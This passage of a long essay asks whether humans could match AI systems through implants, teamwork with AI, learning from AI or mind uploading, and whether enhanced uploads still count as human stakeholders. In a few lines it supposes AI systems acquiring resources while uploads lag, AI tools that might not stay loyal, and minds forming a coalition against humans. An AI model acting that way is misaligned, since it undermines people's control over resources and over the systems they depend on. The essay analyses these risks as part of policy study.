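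Speech conveys information at a similar rate. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits a second for the choice of words, and about 39 if every speech sound is counted. If ordinary conversation carries 13 bits a second, the Shanghai implant conveys about 5 or 6 bits a second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why adding electrodes may not help much beyond this point. An implant with more electrodes can read more of what the brain is doing, including words a person considers and rejects. But only the words the person chooses count as what they meant to say, and choosing them may be the slow part. Predictive software can finish a sentence early, but at some point the software is contributing the ideas.

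Putting information into the brain has similar limits. Jiang points out that a pianist's skill depends on their own hands, hearing and years of corrections, so copying one pianist's brain activity into another person wouldn't transfer the skill.

Zheng and Meister measured people using ordinary bodies, so people could be thinking faster than their mouths and hands can express. Jiang accepts this possibility and says how much faster is an open question. If people think at 100 bits a second, a good enough implant could let them express themselves ten times faster, which would still be far slower than two computers exchanging data.

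### Whether a human adds anything to a stronger AI

A person can also work alongside an AI without changing their brain. Erler and Müller's *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes a true enhancement, which improves a person's own functioning, from a tool like a calculator, which does the task for them. The distinction matters for the capability gap between individual minds, but a party benefits from a calculator whether or not it counts as an enhancement.

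The best-known evidence on teamwork between humans and AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the teams beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. These results are now mostly historical, because the experiments date from before mid-2023 and AI has since become the stronger partner at many more tasks.

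Later work found that people can still help if someone combines the answers well. Zöller and colleagues pooled diagnoses from doctors and language models on more than 2,000 medical cases (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025). Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. The models were much weaker than today's.

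A simple calculation shows how quickly this benefit could shrink. Suppose an AI and a person each estimate the same quantity without bias, with typical errors $a$ and $h$. Averaging the two with the best possible weights gives the person's answer a positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below $a/h$. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error falls to

$$\frac{ah}{\sqrt{a^2+h^2}}$$

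When the AI's error is half the person's, combining their judgements gives an error 11% smaller than the AI's alone. When the AI's error is a tenth of the person's, the reduction is only 0.5%, and even that disappears if shared blind spots push the correlation between their errors above 0.1. In engine-assisted correspondence chess, players now only occasionally find something the engines missed.

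People may remain in the team for other reasons, such as telling the AI what they want it to do, which doesn't depend on how well they can do the work themselves.

### What people have learned from AI

Human skill can also improve when people study what AI does. The Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and strong programs later became widely available for training. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, comparing the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's choice. Human play improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived.

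Players also tried more moves that no one had played before, and those moves got better, which suggests that AI helped them break old habits. Professionals still lose to the programs they learned from, and some of their improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings, which would help less in a position nobody had studied.

Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), tested whether people could learn ideas that only a machine had found. They searched the internal activity of the chess version of AlphaZero for patterns that represented strategic concepts, and kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that another AI could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better the second time. The study had no control group,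 so practice may explain part of the improvement, but people seem able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas. The selection favoured concepts that were easy to teach, so the study doesn't show how many others people could never learn.

### Is any thought closed to humans?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Part of the argument comes from computing. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out each step by hand. If an AI's mind is a program, a patient enough human could in principle do anything it does. AI systems could then differ from people only in speed and memory, and people could use machines to increase both.

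One objection is that a person could work through an AI's program by hand, write down its brilliant answer and have no idea what it meant. Deutsch's claim therefore also requires that a good explanation can always be broken into parts small enough for a human to grasp. Some evidence supports this. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, along with research showing that experts group information into larger chunks. A chess master can treat a familiar arrangement of pieces as one item, and a mathematician can do the same with a theorem.

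Even if Deutsch is right, speed and working memory still decide contests. An idea that takes a person twenty years to understand is open to humans in Deutsch's sense, but it won't help them in a negotiation that ends this week. A person doing one step a second would need about 32 million years to do by hand what a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations a second does in one second. Someone who reads two books a week for 70 years finishes 7,280, while language models train on thousands of times as much text.

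Universality matters more when there is no deadline. Humans at technological maturity could spend centuries studying a finished body of knowledge, especially if they lived much longer, and AI teachers could divide it into manageable pieces. Deutsch's argument is a good reason to expect people to understand far more than they do now, though it gives little reason to expect them to outcompete AI.

### The limits of a biological brain at maturity

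A person at technological maturity could combine all these methods. Genetic changes might make them more capable than any human in history, and they could have perfect tools and excellent teachers. But they would still think with neurons, which are far slower than electronic circuits, and their brain would still have only a small supply of power.

Tools can get around these limits only for work that the person is willing to delegate. If a fraction $f$ of a task has to pass through their own brain and machines do the rest $k$ times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

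$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}$$

If the brain still does 5% of the work, even infinitely fast machines can't make the person more than 20 times faster. Cutting the brain's share to 0.1% raises the limit to 1,000 times, but the person is then approving results and doing very little of the thinking.

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) applies a similar idea to consent. He assumes that the steps that make a decision a person's own must happen in their brain, so a better implant can't raise their capacity for such decisions beyond what the brain can process. He proposes adding living brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would raise the limit but might change who the person is. His conclusion depends on this assumption about the brain, which someone who regarded a trusted implant as part of themselves could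 reject. A mature civilisation might add a great deal of tissue, though signals would still travel slowly through it, and replacing the brain altogether would go beyond enhancing it.

A person who keeps a biological brain could probably understand most of what AI systems discover, given enough time, and could direct machines as capable as any rival's. Together, the person and these machines could therefore match a group of AIs with similar resources, as long as the machines stayed loyal. But the person's own mind seems unable to match a single AI mind wherever speed matters. If the person took four hours to make a decision, an AI mind running a million times faster would have the equivalent of more than 450 years to think about it.

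## Uploading as a route to parity

Uploading means copying a particular person's brain into software that works the way the brain does. An upload would not be limited by slow neurons, as even the most enhanced brain is. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls such a copy an emulation and distinguishes it from a simulation, which only needs to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

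### From a brain to a running program

Technicians first preserve the brain with chemicals that fix the tissue in place, which nobody could survive. They then slice or swell the tissue, so a team that realises too late that it should have recorded another molecule can't scan the same brain again. A 2026 LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that a careful team would scan at least one whole mouse brain, and plausibly many, before a human one.

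The scan has to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, which takes a resolution of about 10 to 15 nanometres. Electron microscopes can do this with extremely thin slices, but their images show almost nothing about which molecules are present. In expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue to around 20 times its normal width. An ordinary light microscope can then resolve the synapses, and dyes can mark particular proteins. The swelling can distort the tissue, and nobody has tried the method on anything close to the size of a human brain.

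Software then traces each neuron through the images. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or merges two, and people have to correct these errors. In a sample of human cortex, the corrections took experts over 3.5 hours per neuron, so a whole brain of 86 billion neurons would need about 300 billion hours. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, Google's PATHFINDER software cuts the human work about eightyfold. The remaining work would still occupy nearly two million people for a year, though better software will probably remove most of it.

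A complete wiring map doesn't show how each neuron behaves. In small animals, researchers can tune a model using recordings of living neurons, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think such recording will probably never be possible in humans. Researchers would therefore have to infer how human neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do.

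Learning is the hardest part of the brain's function to emulate. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but they know much less about how its synapses change over hours or grow and disappear over days. Small chemical differences matter. For example, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and some antidepressants alter how people process emotion. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal for a few minutes and then drift away from the original person.

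Running the model takes a lot of computing, and the amount depends on which biological details matter. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Lu and colleagues have since run a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had to guess the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells. The chips also spent much of their time waiting for data from one another, which faster processors alone wouldn't fix.

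The last step is to check the model against the original. An exact match is unrealistic because tiny errors grow over time, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting differences smaller than the brain's own variation between repeated trials. One test of this kind, ZAPBench, gives a model 10 seconds of activity from a young zebrafish's brain and scores its predictions for the next 30 seconds across more than 70,000 neurons. A human upload would be much harder to test, since nobody would have recorded the activity of the whole brain before scanning destroyed it. Friends could talk to the upload and compare it with the person they remember, but they might not notice a slow change in how it learned.

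### How far the work has got

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap, the only animal with a complete wiring map was a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers have now mapped the fruit fly as well.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Images at 10 nanometres | Largest detailed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 terabytes | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million terabytes | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
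| Human | 86 billion | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes | 1 cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% |

In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of the female fly's brain with 139,255 checked neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Google and its partners published a map of the male's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports. It covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

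Shiu and colleagues have already built a surprisingly good model from the connections in the female map. They gave every neuron the same simple rule: add up the incoming signals, leak a little charge, and fire on reaching a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, until the model's response to sugar looked right. Of the model's 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. That is strong evidence that wiring alone determines a lot of behaviour. But the model had no learning, no hormones, no signalling beyond simple excitation and inhibition, and no background activity, and the tests covered only a few well-studied circuits.

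In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds shares, showed a fly brain model controlling a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae, but the model can't form memories. A human upload with the same defect could hold a short conversation but wouldn't remember it afterwards.

Maps of mammalian brains are far behind. The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers also recorded activity from the same tissue before slicing it. By January 2025 they had checked just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry neurons' signals. The map of a human sample, which surgeons removed while treating epilepsy, includes about 16,000 cells, of which researchers had fully checked 104 when they released the map.

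Two newer projects may help. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes an attempt to give more biologists access to the kind of imaging behind the fly map. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained to predict brain activity might also be only a simulation.

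### The price of a human brain

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons expects better methods to bring the first human wiring map down to about $100 billion and later ones to tens of billions, since the microscopes would already exist. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts an optimised set of microscopes at about $4 billion. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about equipment that nobody has built.

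Schons's optimistic guess is that a working human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s. He says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first one to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't be an upload of any particular person.

These sums would matter little at technological maturity. By then the main question would be whether a preserved brain still contains everything that makes its owner think and learn as they do. If it does, a mature civilisation could presumably read it. But uploads would probably arrive after AI systems that can do most human work. The LessWrong memo forecasts a delay of at least about a year even with superintelligent help, because growing neurons and processing tissue take time. The AI side could use the delay, which might be much longer than a year, to acquire resources.

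### What an upload gains at once

The most obvious gain is speed. On present chips the memo puts the limit at about five times human speed, because the software has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time and thousands of chips have to stay synchronized. Mature hardware could be much faster. Signals between distant parts of a brain take at least a few milliseconds, so an upload could tolerate similar delays in brain time. If it ran a million times faster, a delay of 5 milliseconds would shrink to 5 nanoseconds, in which light travels 1.5 metres. Signals could therefore cross a computer about a metre wide quickly enough to run a human mind at that speed, if engineers could power and cool it.

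Uploads can also copy themselves. The memo estimates that an upload's synapses would take up 3 to 5 petabytes (thousands of terabytes). At a terabyte a second, copying 4 petabytes takes a little over an hour. The copy has every skill of the original, so one surgeon could train for ten years and then become a thousand surgeons. At today's prices, storing a 4-petabyte backup costs about $80,000 a month, while running the upload costs about $40,000 an hour.

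Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes how a society of uploads, or "ems", might use these abilities. He expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people, and a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human. Many would be short-lived copies made for a single task. Competition between copies would push their wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware they ran on, and biological humans would live on their investments.

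In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that uploads could also coordinate better than humans. Copies willing to sacrifice themselves for their group can work together more closely than unrelated people, and competition would favour such groups. Shulman warns that these groups might override human values, but thinks they could also make global agreements easier to reach. Closer cooperation among copies could let uploads avoid some of the waste that weakens large human coalitions.

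Hanson assumed that uploads would come before AI of comparable ability, in which case these advantages would make uploads the most capable minds. AI has instead developed first. Uploading would let humans be copied, backed up and run at different speeds, as AI systems already can be.

### What an upload keeps

An upload keeps the architecture of a brain, which evolved to run on cells. Much of that architecture controls a body or works around the limits of living tissue. A faithful emulation has to reproduce all of it, because nobody would know which parts were safe to leave out.

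An upload could waste nearly all the computing it uses. The memo estimates that a reasonably detailed emulation needs 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, even if it skips idle synapses. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's abilities by any method was 10¹⁵. If both estimates are right, a faithful upload uses 300 to 1,000 times as much computing as an efficient program with the same abilities. On the mature conventional hardware described earlier, at 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, an upload at the upper figure would draw 3 kilowatts at human speed. The efficient program would draw 3 watts, and the original brain used 20 watts.

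The gap looks similar on today's chips. The memo estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors, enough to run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Much of this arithmetic is rough, and Claude did a large part of it, but even with a tenfold error, an upload would need far more processors than a copy of the model.

Thinking faster also doesn't remove some limits. A person who can hold seven items in mind can still hold only seven after uploading, however fast they think. They get more time to write things down and come back to them, which helps with many problems. But an AI designed with a larger working memory would keep its advantage on a problem that requires seeing a hundred connected facts at once.

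### Whether uploads must be rewritten

These handicaps suggest that emulation is only the first stage of reaching parity. A mature civilisation knows the most efficient designs for minds, and AI systems can use them from the start. An upload can catch up by replacing its inefficient parts, such as a slow way of learning or a small working memory. Any inefficient part it chooses to keep leaves it at a disadvantage. Full parity would therefore require replacing parts until little of the brain's original architecture was left.

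One way to do this is distillation, which developers already use to copy AI models. A smaller network would learn to reproduce the upload's activity. According to the memo, this could work with fairly little compute for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but it is much less certain to capture how their beliefs and memories change over years. The training might require running copies of the upload through those years, perhaps many times, which raises the question of what the copies would have to live through.

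Direct changes to an upload's mind are risky too. If a common drug can alter someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could alter it much more. Backups help, because an upload can try a change on a copy and return to the old version if it goes wrong. But they don't help anyone judge whether the new version's different opinions are an improvement or damage. It is a separate question whether the result would be the same person, or would still count as human when comparing humans with AI.

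The argument may also overstate how much an upload would have to give up. Only features that take a lot of computation put an upload at a disadvantage, and a person's memories, tastes and loyalties might take very little. Many designs may be almost as efficient as one another, with some much more human than others. Very few practical contests require exact parity, so an upload could keep some inefficient habits and fall only slightly behind.

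The best reply is that uploads can leave most of the work to AI tools. They would then need to be fast enough to direct the tools, but they wouldn't need to be efficient enough to do everything themselves. Biological humans can use the same tools, but their slowness limits how quickly the work gets done. If the brain still does 5% of the work on a task, tools can speed up the task by at most 20 times. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would raise that limit to 20,000 times.

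This reply works only if the tools stay loyal and the uploads can direct very large numbers of them. It also makes the uploads' own abilities less important, since they could remain much less capable than a leading AI mind while their side gets almost as much from each kilowatt as its rival.

### The same minds with little hardware

Suppose a mature world has 100 gigawatts of power for computing, of which AI systems own 99 and uploads own 1. Every mind runs at human speed and is equally good at the work, so the two sides have parity per mind. As in the estimates above, an AI mind uses 3 watts and a faithful upload uses 3 kilowatts.

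The AI side can run 33 billion minds and the uploads only about 333,000. If the uploads rewrite themselves to use 3 watts each, they can run 333 million, but the AI side still has 99 times as many. The table compares this case with uploads that need less power and with uploads that use AI tools, where the tools' output counts towards the uploads' side.

| What the uploads do | AI lead per watt | AI lead as a party | Share of power uploads need for parity as a party |
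|---|---|---|---|
| Run only faithful uploads | 1,000 to 1 | 99,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Cut their running cost tenfold | 100 to 1 | 9,900 to 1 | 99% |
| Spend half their power on AI tools | 2 to 1 | 198 to 1 | 67% |
| Spend 99% of their power on AI tools | 1.01 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 50.3% |
| Rewrite themselves completely | None | 99 to 1 | 50% |

Using AI tools closes nearly all of the gap per watt without rewriting anyone's mind, but it reduces oversight. If 99% of the power goes to tools, there are about 3,300 uploads and 330 million tools, so an upload that never slept could give each of its tools less than a second of attention a day. If half the power goes to tools, each tool gets about a minute and a half, but the combined output of uploads and tools falls by half. Uploads that trusted their tools less would probably choose a more even split.

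The numbers depend on how much computing the brain's work takes. If an efficient mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second instead of 10¹⁵, a faithful upload needs only ten times as much computing as an AI mind, and rewriting it gains much less. The 99-to-1 difference in power would remain, and making more copies wouldn't reduce it, because 1 gigawatt can run only so many minds at once. Even completely rewritten uploads would have to increase their holdings from 1 gigawatt to 50 to reach parity as a group.

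## Whether humans who reach parity still count as human stakeholders

Suppose humans and AI systems sign an agreement that reserves a terawatt of power for "humans". With eight billion people, that comes to 125 watts each, slightly more than the 100 watts a human body uses. A thousand people then upload their minds, speed them up a thousandfold and rewrite them until they match the leading AI systems. They still claim their share of the power, and they offer to negotiate for everyone else, since no other humans can keep up with the AI side.

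The AI side might object that these thousand minds are no longer human, because they run on the same hardware as AI systems and think in much the same way. If the objection succeeds, the human side loses its most capable members, and if it fails, biological people have to rely on minds very unlike their own. A stakeholder is someone whose interests or consent an arrangement has to take into account, and the meaning of "human" doesn't determine whether the thousand still count as human stakeholders.

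Whoever drafts the agreement could decide who counts as a human stakeholder by personal identity (whether this is the same person who was human at the signing), descent from humans, shared values or shared interests, but these tests give different results.

| | Same person as at the signing | Descends from humans | Shares human values | Shares biological needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child born later | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
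| Uploaded, rewritten person | Disputed | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| New copy of that upload | Disputed | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| AI trained on human writing | No | Only loosely | Depends on training | No |

### Is the upload the same person?

Identity matters here because an agreement is a kind of promise, and a promise to look after someone normally lapses if they die. The best argument for survival relies on gradual replacement. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a man called Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced each month with silicon circuits that work exactly like the tissue they replace. Dave seems to survive each month's change. If he is the same person after every step, he is the same person after 100 months, when none of the original brain remains. Anyone who disagrees has to explain which step killed him, even if each step replaces only one neuron.

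Chalmers extends this to enhancement. If someone overhauls their mind one component at a time and stays psychologically continuous throughout, he thinks it is reasonable to say they survive, even with a wholly different cognitive architecture at the end. The thousand could therefore still be the people who signed, if they changed gradually.

A similar argument would prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand. Perhaps survival comes in degrees. If Dave's degree of survival each month were 99% of the month before, it would be about 37% after 100 months. Chalmers replies that our brains already replace their matter over the years, and we don't think this gradually kills us. That reply works well for replacement with exact equivalents, but less well for rewriting, where the new parts are designed to work differently.

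Chalmers is less sure that a person survives if their brain is scanned and a copy is run. If the scan leaves the original person, Dave, unharmed, there are two people, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends and that DigiDave is someone new. If so, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, thinks no transfer of information could move a person into a computer. People appear to be biological organisms, and sending information about an organism doesn't move the organism, which stays behind in whatever condition the scan left it. Olson also considers the popular view that you survive uploading as long as it produces only one continuation of you. On that view, if Martians secretly scanned your brain and ran a copy, you would immediately cease to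 exist, even though nothing had happened to your body.

Transplants are the usual difficulty for the view that people are organisms. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Derek Parfit imagines surgeons grafting his head onto his brother's body. He expects most of us to agree, on reflection, that the person who wakes up is Parfit. Someone who thinks people are organisms can reply that an animal survives if its most important parts do, but this reply gives the brain a special role.

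Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi object that uploading would put a gap in a person's existence, and they hold that material things can't have such gaps. Olson agrees that uploading fails but says he can't understand their argument for ruling out gaps. A watch that is taken apart and reassembled a month later seems to be the same watch. Schneider is also pessimistic about gradual replacement, because she thinks it raises the same problems. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends the gradual method by appealing to immanent causation, in which a thing persists by causing its own later states. A brain that keeps working through each small replacement arguably does this, but when a brain is scanned, a machine produces the later states.

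Parfit argues that identity isn't what matters. Suppose surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people. But if only one half had survived, he would have survived as that person. His relation to each of them is just as good when there are two, so he has lost nothing worth caring about. Once we know what will happen to the body and mind, Parfit says, whether the result is "me" is only a question about language.

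This conclusion might comfort someone about to upload, but it doesn't help whoever drafts the agreement, because a legal text has to use one description or another. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) also challenges the moral lessons Parfit drew from that conclusion, including that the separateness of persons matters less than we think. Separateness here means that a benefit to one person doesn't cancel out a harm to another, and people who stay biological would want the agreement to respect that.

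Philosophers are unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey on whether a person survives having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of about 1,000 who answered, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is death, and 27.5% chose survival. Opinions may change if uploading becomes common. Chalmers expects most people to accept it once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did.

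### Descent and shared interests

Descent also involves a choice, though it looks easier to check. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) compares personal identity with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, a father might have been just the man who took on the role. Genetics added another fact, which only some societies treat as decisive. The drafters would similarly have to decide whether building a mind, copying one or training one on human writing counts as parenthood.

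Robin Hanson, who forecast a society of uploads, gives the broadest answer. He regards descendants of any kind, including AI, as humanity's heirs. Carlsmith describes him as criticizing people who fear AI for treating it as alien and wanting too much control over the values of the future. Future humans may also have values that would shock us, and we don't usually think this entitles us to control them.

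This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who assumes that the future must share present values, but it doesn't help decide who gets the terawatt. If AI systems count as human by descent, the agreement protects nobody, because it reserves power for everyone. Heirs also usually inherit after their parents die, but here the human parents are still alive and need the power.

Uploading changes what people need, which is a problem for the interests test. Uploads need hardware and cooling instead of food and clean air. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that a digital mind with more hardware can run faster and so fit more life into each year. A biological person who already lives comfortably gains little from another kilowatt, but an upload could keep benefiting from more. In a dispute about covering farmland with solar panels, the thousand might have more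 in common with the AI side.

The agreement could change the negotiators' incentives by reducing their own power whenever biological people didn't get enough. This might make the negotiators better representatives, but the same rule could also make an AI a better representative. Sharing people's interests is a good qualification for representing them, but it doesn't make a negotiator human.

### Values after enhancement

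The thousand might also stop wanting what other people want. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith examines the common argument about AI that two sets of values can agree in everyday life and still recommend completely different futures when a powerful agent pursues them to the limit. If even a small error in an AI's values would therefore make its ideal future worthless to us, he asks, why wouldn't the small differences between humans' values do the same?

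His examples are people who seem very similar. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both give to charity today, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure and see each other's universe as a waste.

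The argument that small differences in values become disastrous works only if the correlation between people's values breaks down among the most extreme futures. Suppose two people score every possible future, their scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The best of a thousand futures by one person's values is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. By the other's values, that future is expected to be about 2.9 above average, which is still excellent. More powerful optimisation doesn't change that proportion as long as the correlation holds. Carlsmith says the argument needs a much better account of when and why the correlation would break down.

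Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient assumption that humans would come to agree if they all reflected carefully. He still thinks a great many people would create a far better future than an AI that only wanted paperclips. He suggests that the real danger is letting any one agent take control of everything. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop anyone from imposing their own values on the rest.

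A commenter on the essay points out that if adding powerful beings with different values always made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. But they accept that the newcomers could be bad for us if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. A thousand uploads who shared hardware, speed and needs with AIs might well join such a coalition.

The uploads could guard against drift by letting earlier saved versions of themselves observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it, as *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests. Without this check, an upload might adopt a new motive that also made it unwilling to change back. The veto would have to belong to a much earlier version, because if each version only approved the next, many small changes could still add up to a result the original would have hated.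 But the original might also veto an improvement because it wasn't yet wise enough to see its value.

### Whether enhanced people could matter more

Some philosophers think that enhanced people could have a higher moral status than ordinary people, so that their interests would count for more. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act and answer for their conduct is a person, and being better at these things doesn't make someone more of a person. In the same year, Jeff McMahan explored the possibility that greater capacities do raise moral status. People usually justify protecting humans more than animals by citing humans' greater mental capacities. If that is right, beings with far greater capacities might deserve more protection than ordinary humans.

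Thomas Douglas later argued that Buchanan's reply fails, but he didn't conclude that enhancement would be unjust. Ordinary people might lose some protection against being harmed for others' benefit, but the enhanced would gain protection, so the distribution need not be worse. Nicholas Agar also thinks such beings are possible, but he opposes creating them. Shulman and Bostrom describe his position as holding that humans have reason to prevent the creation of posthumans whose greater status, power and capacity for well-being would give them the dominant claim to scarce resources.

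Buchanan's threshold fits how we treat differences among people now, since nobody thinks a genius's broken leg matters more than anyone else's. McMahan's argument is harder to dismiss if the gap becomes as large as the one between humans and animals. But even if everyone's life counts equally, the thousand could have a powerful claim to scarce energy. On the earlier estimates, a fully rewritten upload runs on 3 watts, so the 100 watts that keep one body alive could run 33 uploads. The uploads can argue that they would put the energy to better use.

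Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets far more well-being from resources than a human a "super-beneficiary". They propose a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would find this almost as good as giving the new beings everything. Most humans might find it over 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't separate the case where one mind outweighs a human from the case where many minds do so collectively. Limits on copying could keep the number of minds down, but they wouldn't reduce the claim of a single extraordinary mind.

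### Copies and votes

Suppose an uploaded resident of a city starts copying themselves the day before a local election in which 800,000 other people can vote. Copying an upload takes a little over an hour, so if every copy also copies itself, 20 rounds produce more than a million copies in about 22 hours, given enough hardware.

| Voting rule | Votes for the resident and a million copies | Share of all votes |
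|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1,000,001 | 56% |
| Copies share the resident's vote | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Each copy gains 2% of a vote a year, after 10 years | 200,001 | 20% |
| The same rule after 40 years | 800,001 | 50% |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that copies of the same mind could share one vote. This removes the incentive to make copies for an election, but it becomes unfair as the copies lead separate lives. After 50 years, a million copies might have different jobs, friends and opinions, but each would still have only a millionth of a vote. Phasing in full votes would be fairer but would only postpone a takeover by the copies, unless something also limited their number.

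Dividing the reserved power equally creates the same problem. If each of the thousand uploads made two million copies, there would be ten billion claimants, and everyone's share would fall from 125 watts to 100. Any more copies would leave biological people with less power than their bodies use, while an upload that runs on 3 watts would still have far more than it needed.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore also consider birth quotas and requiring parents to post a bond to cover a new mind's needs. A bond would prevent destitution but wouldn't stop a rich faction from buying an election. They add that the law might limit the political power of illegal copies. They offer their proposals very tentatively.

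These rules might look like discrimination. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. On that principle, running on silicon couldn't make an upload, or an AI with the same kind of mind, matter less. But equal status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict births. A limit is much easier to justify to uploads if we would accept it for ourselves in that position.

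Kent asks whether running the same happy life a million times is a million times as good as running it once, or only about as good. Scanning one person and copying the result would probably take fewer resources than scanning a million different people, so a rule that gave every copy full weight would encourage a civilisation to fill itself with copies of one person.

### People who remain unenhanced

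If only some humans reach parity, the gap reappears between them and everyone else. If a thousand of them represented the rest, humans as a group might be as capable as the AIs, but nearly all humans would depend on representatives they couldn't supervise. If those representatives ran at a thousand times human speed, they would experience nearly three years for every day that biological voters had to consider a proposal.

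Bostrom and Shulman warn that faster minds could also make politics much less stable for everyone else. If uploads had a revolution every 50 years of their subjective time, a biological person would live through one every 18 days. Someone who lived 80 years would go through 1,600 of them and could lose everything in any one. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace and lasting economic protections.

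They also suggest that everyone should have the option of becoming posthuman, and that existing humanity might control about 10% of accessible resources, widely distributed. The option would make the gap fairer, since nobody would fall behind only because they were poor. But it would be of little use to someone who agreed with Olson that uploading kills the person who tries it. Other people might refuse for religious reasons, or because they liked being human.

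Digital minds could protect humans who refuse enhancement. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold human rights and design their successors to want the same. They compare this to how societies already support minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. But they see an ethical problem in engineering new minds to consent. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect existing institutions, even though parents already teach them to.

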